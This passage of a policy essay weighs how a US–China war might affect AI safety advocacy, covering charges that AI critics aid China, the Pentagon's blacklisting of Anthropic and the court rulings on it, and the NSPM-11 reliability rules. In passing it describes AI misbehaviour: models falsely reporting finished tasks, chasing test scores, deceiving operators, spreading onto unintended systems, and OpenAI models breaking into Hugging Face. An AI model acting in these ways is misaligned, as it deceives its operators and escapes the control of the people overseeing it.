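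The government could also act against scientists who had no secrets. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 1952 the State Department refused him a passport, so he missed a London meeting on the structure of proteins, his own field. It gave him one in 1954, when he had to travel to Stockholm to collect a Nobel Prize. Wang writes that scientists who challenged official policy also risked losing grants for unclassified work, and universities blacklisted those who would not cooperate with investigators.

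### What survived

Civilian control of atomic energy survived the attacks on the people who had campaigned for it. Wang explains that Thomas's committee could not interfere with the 1946 law because the more powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy defended its own jurisdiction. No committee in Congress yet protects AI safety law in this way, though governors and state legislators might defend their own statutes.

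The campaign against nuclear testing also outlasted the pressure. In 1957 Pauling launched a petition for a test ban with help from Condon, by then a professor in St. Louis. More than 11,000 scientists worldwide eventually signed it. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that Pauling name the people who had collected the signatures, but he refused and the senators did not punish him. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though testing continued underground. Scientists had supplied much of the evidence on radioactive fallout, but the scare of the Cuban missile crisis probably mattered more to the leaders who signed.

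Scientists who kept quiet are harder to count than those whose careers survived charges of disloyalty. In *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (2000), Wang stresses how far anticommunism stifled debate among scientists. If she is right, the famous cases understate the loss of debate. Condon and Pauling had reputations that brought them defenders and new employers, but a junior physicist with the same opinions had good reason to say nothing.

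### The charge that AI critics help China

Opponents of AI safety advocates have most often accused them of self-interest. In October 2025, for example, David Sacks said that Anthropic was spreading fear to get rules that suited it. During 2026, it became common to make the more serious charge that resistance to AI serves China and may have foreign funding.

The main target was the movement against data centers, which differs from the safety movement. Its members are mostly residents worried about electricity bills, water and pollution. Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans, and 63 percent of Republicans, opposed having a data center in their area (Hampton 2026, *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors'*). In a May report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, blamed much of this opposition on foreign sources: Chinese state media, American groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American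 businessman who lives in Shanghai, and charities linked to European billionaires.

Republicans in Congress took up the claim. In June, House Energy and Commerce leaders asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wrote to the Justice Department, asking it to investigate a network that he said the Chinese Communist Party led (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). In July, six House members asked in a letter whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should have to register as foreign agents (Representative Gooden's office, 2026). Many AI safety groups lobby for export controls on chips, so the question could have covered them, though they are unlikely allies of China, whose government opposes those controls.

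Critics aimed the charge more directly at safety advocacy after Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion of "the existential threat of AI" on 29 April. Two of the four panelists, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, were Chinese experts with government roles. Cotton cited the event in his letter, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was inviting foreigners to tell Americans how to regulate AI, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. The partisan newsletter amuseonx went further in *Beijing's Trojan Horse* (2026), arguing that groups promoting state AI laws advance Chinese interests whether or not their members know it, and that preemption was therefore a matter of national security.

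There is some evidence of Chinese activity. In June OpenAI described a group of accounts in China that had spread messages against data centers. In August Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported on a suspected Chinese bot farm on X. But *Trump Tears Into Data Center Skeptics* (Christoph, 2026), an article on a conservative site, reported that only about 200 of the bot farm's roughly 200,000 accounts had posted about AI and energy.

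The evidence that China created or directs the opposition is much weaker. Portuondo (2026) notes in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that the reports behind the House letter relied on funding links, similar messages and shared ideology, and did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and American campaigns. Experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* thought any interference was adding to existing tensions. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who had blamed China for opposition to his planned data center in Utah, later conceded that he had no evidence, Hampton reports, and two groups he had named sued him for defamation. When asked in June whether he worried that China was funding the movement, Trump said no.

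ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wrote a British bill to ban superintelligent AI and was consulted on Sanders's American one. Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, complains that neither sponsor's press materials mentioned the group's role, which voters might reasonably want to know about. But Britain is an American ally, and Ji had to correct the headline's claim because ControlAI had only advised on the American bill.

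Most of the movement's large donors are American. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, said that a network around the philanthropy Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion, and the New York Post repeated the figure in an article on AI "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the article deceptive. Coefficient Giving's main donor is Dustin Moskovitz, an American co-founder of Facebook, and much of its money goes to causes such as malaria prevention. The movement's opponents also spend heavily. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports WIRED's finding that Build American AI, a group tied to the technology industry, paid social media personalities to promote American AI and warn about China's.

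### The calls to pace AI development

The accusations intensified after people inside the AI companies began asking for ways to slow down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They warned that AI systems able to do AI research might improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research.

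The open letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which TheZvi, a commentator who endorsed the letter, thought explained why so many people could sign (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It soon had 1,293 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, whereas the employer of the 70 people who signed Szilard's petition kept it secret.

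In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone within the decade. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him.

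Sacks replied the next day that the two companies led the field and could slow down whenever they liked. In the same post, he said that China was very unlikely to join an agreement and suggested that the appeal might be an "election-season psyop" (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He later suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

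Trump's reply on 14 September was more threatening. He mocked Amodei by name, claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and described a conspiracy against AI and data centers that pleased only China. He ended with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". Republic World's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!* reports that China's state-run Global Times was criticizing Amodei at about the same time, which casts some doubt on the claim that China welcomed his appeal.

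Others in the White House disagreed with Trump. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Bessent, who had attacked Sanders in the spring, were meeting other officials almost daily to discuss possible limits on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Two weeks after the post, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies, including Anthropic. In peacetime, a public charge of helping China did not keep the company out of the accord. But Amodei runs a business that the government needs, and an employee of a small nonprofit would have less bargaining power.

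A war would weaken the advocates' best answer to the charge of disloyalty. They ask for joint restraint, which would not give China a lead if China also complied. After the summit of September 2026, they could point out that Trump's government had agreed to talk to Beijing about the risks of AI. If Chinese and American forces were fighting, few people would expect an agreement on joint restraint soon, and a call to limit the pace of AI development would sound like a call for the United States to slow down alone. The scientists who campaigned for a test ban could propose a treaty partly because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly.

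### Who would be exposed

The table sets the instruments that officials used against scientists beside the nearest equivalents for AI advocates.

| Instrument | Use against scientists | Nearest equivalent for AI advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | The AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's and the Navy withdrew Condon's | Removal of developers' employees from classified work |
| Travel papers | The State Department refused Pauling a passport | Refusal or loss of visas for foreign staff |
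| Money | New York University feared for its federal funds | Inquiries into nonprofits' donors and tax status |
| Congressional hearings | House members questioned Condon for six hours | Hearings or demands for documents, depending on who runs the committees |

Congressional hearings look like the smallest danger in 2027, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. Thomas could pursue Condon because Republicans had won control of the House. The executive branch would still have the other tools.

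Few people in independent safety groups hold clearances, so officials could not end their careers by withdrawing one. But if a war moved the most capable models into classified projects, the developers' employees who tested those models would need clearances, which the government normally gives only to American citizens. Many researchers could not qualify, whatever their opinions. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports a count by the think tank MacroPolo, based on papers from 2022, in which researchers from China made up 38 percent of the top AI specialists working in the United States and Americans 37 percent.

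Chinese researchers would probably face suspicion first, some of it from other safety advocates. Coxon has said he is 90 percent sure that China already has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Spying on AI developers is plausible, as it was at Los Alamos, but a claim like Coxon's could greatly harm innocent people in the first weeks of a war.

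The closest precedent is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the army withdrew his clearance over alleged communist ties. He tried to go home, but immigration officials kept him in the United States for five years. For most of that time, American and Chinese troops were fighting in Korea. In 1955 the government let him leave for China, where he later led the missile program.

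The United States has already used visa restrictions against foreign citizens who argue for technology regulation. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, who had championed the Digital Services Act as a European commissioner. Another was Imran Ahmed, a legal resident of the United States who runs a group that studies online hate. A judge blocked the government from detaining him. In a declared war with China, the president could go further under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets him detain and deport citizens of the enemy country. Congress has not declared war since 1942, but the act also applies to an invasion or threatened invasion of American territory.

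Independent groups are most exposed through their funding, because a handful of donors support much of the field. In September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that directed more enforcement of foreign-agent law toward nongovernmental organizations, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*. An investigation could frighten donors even if it led to no charges. Companies can apply similar pressure. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to learn who was funding them. Encode's general counsel said the demand also covered his private messages about the bill.

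Police attention could discourage less prominent supporters. Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages* summarizes a WIRED investigation into documents showing that police analysts warned of "anti-tech violent extremism" and monitored lawful protests against data centers. The police have a duty to prevent attacks on AI companies. Mauro Lubrano, a researcher whose work on such extremism circulated among the analysts, told WIRED that the violence should not become an excuse to treat AI as a security issue and silence its critics.

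### What the law protects

The First Amendment protects advocates better now than it protected dissenters in the early Cold War. In 1951, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences for Communist Party leaders who had taught and advocated revolution. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government has been able to punish advocacy only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A speech or petition for slower AI development falls far short of that standard, even in wartime. In 2024 the Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing people for their opinions, and in 2026 a federal judge relied on the First Amendment rule against retaliation in ruling for Anthropic.

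Courts have also limited the government's power to withhold passports. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorized the State Department to refuse passports because of people's beliefs. But in 1981 it let the department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. The executive still has almost complete control over security clearances, since the Court ruled in 1988 that judges should rarely second-guess a decision to refuse one. Foreign citizens have less legal protection than Americans. In 1952 the Court allowed the deportation of immigrants for past membership of the Communist Party. In 2025, however, a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics over their pro-Palestinian views.

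The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) would be the most likely legal basis for a wartime case against an advocacy group. It requires people who try to influence American policy "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal to register and disclose their work. A related statute makes it a crime to act as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Mondaq's *FARA's Future* explains that foreign principals include private organizations and individuals as well as governments. An American group that campaigned at the request of a London charity might therefore have to register, unless an exemption applied. It would not have to register merely because it agreed with the charity.

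In 1951 prosecutors used FARA against the civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois, who had circulated an international petition against nuclear weapons. According to Reason's *Does Reporting Bad News About the Iran War Make You a Foreign Agent?* (2026), the judge threw the case out because prosecutors had no evidence of concrete Soviet ties. The article also describes a milder episode from the Iran war, in which a White House account suggested that the journalist Tim Miller register as a foreign agent after he shared a description of an Iranian television report on the ceasefire talks. FARA clearly did not cover what he did, but such a threat can alarm someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

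On 16 September 2026, two days after Trump's warning to traitors, the Justice Department issued a public reminder about both statutes, saying that people who joined demonstrations as agents of a foreign power could face up to five years in prison. The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* also quotes the department's promise not to act against constitutionally protected speech. The notice did not mention AI, and no public evidence connects it to Trump's post, but its timing may have worried activists.

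The First Amendment restrains only the government, so employees who criticize their own company need other protection. California's labor code bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities. Most frontier developers are based there, so this should help employees who sign open letters. The state's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who assess risks for the companies, but not outside advocates. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but it has not become law.

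Employees who work on military contracts have an older federal protection. A Defense Department contractor may not punish a worker for telling a member of Congress or an inspector general about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The protection does not cover telling a newspaper. A safety engineer who thought a classified model was deceiving its operators could therefore lawfully report it to such officials, but she would have to rely on them to act and could not join a public campaign about what she had seen.

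## AI companies as defense contractors

AI developers have their own reasons to avoid trouble with the government, because it is also their customer. A military contract brings revenue, and other cautious buyers may trust a company that handles military secrets. The contract also lets officials pressure the company. They can cancel the contract or tell other contractors to stay away from the company. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both measures against Anthropic after it refused to drop two limits on the military's use of its model, Claude.

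### Contracts and their terms

The largest AI companies once avoided working on weapons. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI's policies banned military use until January 2024. Google dropped its promise in February 2025, and that July the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

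Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of its work there. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, the version for national security work. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret projects.

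Claude Gov's terms allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see how the military used the model and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

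On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such terms the military may use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy forbids it. The only limits left would be the law and the Pentagon's own rules, and a defense secretary can rewrite those rules.

Anthropic's competitors took over the work. xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified systems in February, and OpenAI announced a deal on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. But OpenAI says its contracts contain limits too. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles from July that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions".

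It is unclear how these limits fit with "any lawful use" terms. They may mostly restate existing law and Pentagon policy, in which case they would weaken if the law or the policy did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees, though he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the business to OpenAI.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

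The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

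In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on the abuse of AI by democracies, and newspapers began to report on the negotiations. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from national security procurement, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

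The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the following day. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military went on using Anthropic's models to support that war.

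Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. The only analysis supporting it was a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The announcements quickly frightened companies outside the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

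### Two courts and two statutes

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The announcements of 27 February attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public.

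Lin also found the technical case very weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the undisputed evidence showed that a deployed model does not change, that Anthropic cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened days earlier to treat the company as essential to national security, and that officials were still discussing how to use its newest model, Mythos.

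The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's summary of the ruling. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from the company. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had barely argued it.

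On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, whereas the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought that only its actions mattered.

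The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears, noting that Claude had refused tasks that government users requested and that the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation overseas. This evidence was weaker than it sounds. The refusals that government lawyers described in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the operation.

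In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the 2018 act to counter threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority did not say how far its reading of the act extends, but most software makers build some restrictions into their products.

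| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result for Anthropic | The government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors fell | It stays excluded from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon |

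Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which concerned a differently worded statute. But the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

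### Should a supplier be able to limit military operations?

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how weapons are used, because voters can remove a president who misuses them but not the chief executive of a software company. Commanders also need to know in advance what a system will do, and an AI developer, unlike a missile maker, can build its opinions into its product by training it to refuse. Katsas worried that a defense system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

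As an example, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If Chinese missiles were flying toward Taiwan, nobody could wait for that call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

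These are good reasons to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. They also partly support keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, because a targeting program that a subcontractor built on Claude could refuse in the same way. But they do not explain why housing regulators had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the Army should not have used it to write advertisements.

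Anthropic answers that it stated its limits openly, never tried to stop a particular operation, and knows better than its customers where its model fails. This is convincing for autonomous weapons, because judging whether a model is reliable enough for a task, like judging whether a bridge can carry tanks, does not amount to commanding the military. It is less convincing for surveillance, because Anthropic was objecting partly to what the law permits. Many Americans may share that objection, but democracies usually fix a weak surveillance law by passing a stronger one. Until Congress does so, the company's refusal may be the only limit on such surveillance.

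The government's argument about unpredictability applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only reason to treat Claude differently.

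### What the case suggests about a larger war

The dispute was months old when the bombing of Iran began, so the war did not cause it. The case is therefore little evidence of whether war makes officials more likely to punish an AI company. But in his memo, Michael did hold it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude "during a time of active military operations". A larger war would involve many more operations that a company could question.

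The case is better evidence of how quickly courts can act. Lin's first order came 27 days after the announcements, which is fast for a lawsuit but might be too slow in a blockade lasting a few weeks. Her final ruling took six months and came five days before the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that officials were already deploying other frontier models adapted for military use. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, the Pentagon will have little reason to switch back.

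The war with Iran did affect one court decision. In March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges refused on 8 April, a day after the United States and Iran announced a ceasefire. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing "during an active military conflict". If American ships were sinking off Taiwan, judges would be even less willing to intervene.

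The remedy was also partial, because the government had used two statutes and "only had to win once", as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's civilian business, which is worth far more than its military work. But the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act gives a wartime defense secretary a tested way to exclude any supplier whose product has built-in limits he dislikes.

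Anthropic could afford to fight. It claims that the designation has cost it billions of dollars, and it told Lin that it expected the full measures to cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent. But on 19 November it began trading on the stock market after raising about $81.3 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The July 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. A start-up that earned most of its money from the Pentagon could hardly have refused Hegseth for three days or sued him for nine months.

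A Taiwan war could also make a developer harder to replace. If advanced chips stopped arriving, the Pentagon could not easily wait six months for a competitor to take over classified work. The government's interest in Mythos shows that officials will work with a company they have called a threat if its model is good enough. A company that is hard to replace could more easily insist on limits, but officials would also have more reason to force it to drop them.

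### Whether contracts weaken support for regulation

A company with military contracts has three reasons to say less about safety. It may lose the contracts, as Anthropic did. It may lose customers who are themselves contractors and fear the same treatment. And the government may use its warnings against it. In November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish fewer such statements.

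There is some evidence of caution. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies wrote that the government's actions threatened professional debate about the technology's risks. But both groups still spoke out. Technology associations that represent many federal contractors filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington, as did employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity. Anthropic also kept campaigning. Amodei published his call to pace AI development in September, between the two rulings, and Anthropic signed the White House accord that month.

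OpenAI is the more useful test, because it kept its contracts. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI has told Governor Newsom it supports annual independent audits and a requirement for effective shutdown controls. It also favors federal testing of advanced models and a law on the riskiest military uses of AI. Its military contracts did not prevent it from taking these positions, though they probably did not cause it to take them. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company had good reason to look responsible.

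Defense contracts may even give developers a reason to want a law on military AI. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons, a company that refused to supply them would not lose the business to a competitor that agreed, and a defense secretary could not accuse it of seizing a veto over operations. The ban would also still apply if the Pentagon changed suppliers, whereas Anthropic's limits stopped applying on the Pentagon's classified networks once Claude was no longer used there.

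A contractor gives up little by supporting audits and testing as long as the rules exempt its work for the government, as SB 53 partly does. A developer could therefore campaign sincerely for stricter civilian rules while saying nothing about the models it supplies to the Navy. In a Taiwan war, those might be its most capable models. The Navy might also provide a much larger share of its income if a chip shortage forced it to turn away ordinary customers.

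It is better to ask a contractor whether it would accept safety duties that also covered its military models. A Senate bill could soon test this. It would deal with incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Developers that supported the bill before a war would find it harder to argue for an exemption after the war started.

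## Presenting AI safety as military reliability

Advocates who want safety duties to cover the Navy's own models have to persuade officers. In a war, few officers would have time for a warning about catastrophic risk, but officers would listen to a warning that a weapon might fail. Advocates could therefore argue that an untrustworthy model is a bad weapon. During a blockade, for example, an engineer could tell the Navy that its new model sometimes reports success on tasks it has not finished, without mentioning treaties, disclosure or slower development.

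The administration already uses much of this language. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It replaced a memorandum Biden issued in October 2024.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The table shortens the memorandum's definitions and adds an example of each failure in a model that the Navy uses to find flaws in Chinese port software.

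| Property | Definition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | The model reports flaws that do not exist |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance in varied circumstances, even unintended ones | It stops working when a port changes its software |
| Steerability | Shaping a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives | It pursues a high score on its tests instead of finding usable flaws |
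| Controllability | Monitoring a system's operation and results, and correcting it as needed | It spreads to a hospital's computers and nobody notices |

Steerability comes closest to what AI safety researchers call alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals people intend. Because the definition refers to "internal behavior", researchers who study a model's inner workings to identify its goals could fairly say they are doing what the president asked for.

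Trump told agencies to prioritize research on technologies that enable these four properties in their missions. He also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to write standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policy to turn into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Such requirements would matter more to developers than the research order, because nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum itself.

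NSPM-11 also restricts what a developer may do after it delivers a model. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without federal approval. The ban would help protect the military from an enemy with a hidden off switch. But a developer that discovered its model was deceiving operators could no longer withdraw it without first convincing officials, who might be relying on the model in a battle. The White House's *Fact Sheet* extends the ban to any entity, "commercial or otherwise". A fact sheet has no legal force, but officials could cite this one against the emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom's experts proposed for California.

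The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz both connect these provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. On paper, an agency could also use the rule to drop a supplier whose models kept failing their tests, because the policy includes reliability and rigorous testing.

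### Speed and the overdue directive

The Pentagon's AI strategy puts more weight on speed. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued it on 9 January under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the three memoranda issued that day, including the strategy, as an agenda for moving at wartime speed.

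In a speech at SpaceX after the memoranda, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* attributes a nearly identical sentence to the strategy memorandum. Hegseth was complaining about slow staffing and committee cycles, so he may have meant agreement among the Pentagon's offices rather than alignment in the sense AI researchers use. Neither reading helps advocates, because reliability arguments usually reach commanders through the offices that review and test weapons.

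NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The latest version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* from January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

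Outside experts spent the summer arguing about what the update should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wrote that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed counting as a weapon the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the Pentagon adopted this proposal, a frontier model that chose targets would need the same tests and reviews as a missile, which would do more for the reliability strategy than anything in NSPM-11.

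By early December 2026 the Pentagon had apparently not announced a revised directive. It may have finished one without publishing it, or the revision may be late. If war began before a new version took effect, the 2023 text, including the waiver, would still apply.

Hegseth has moved faster on the weapons themselves. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

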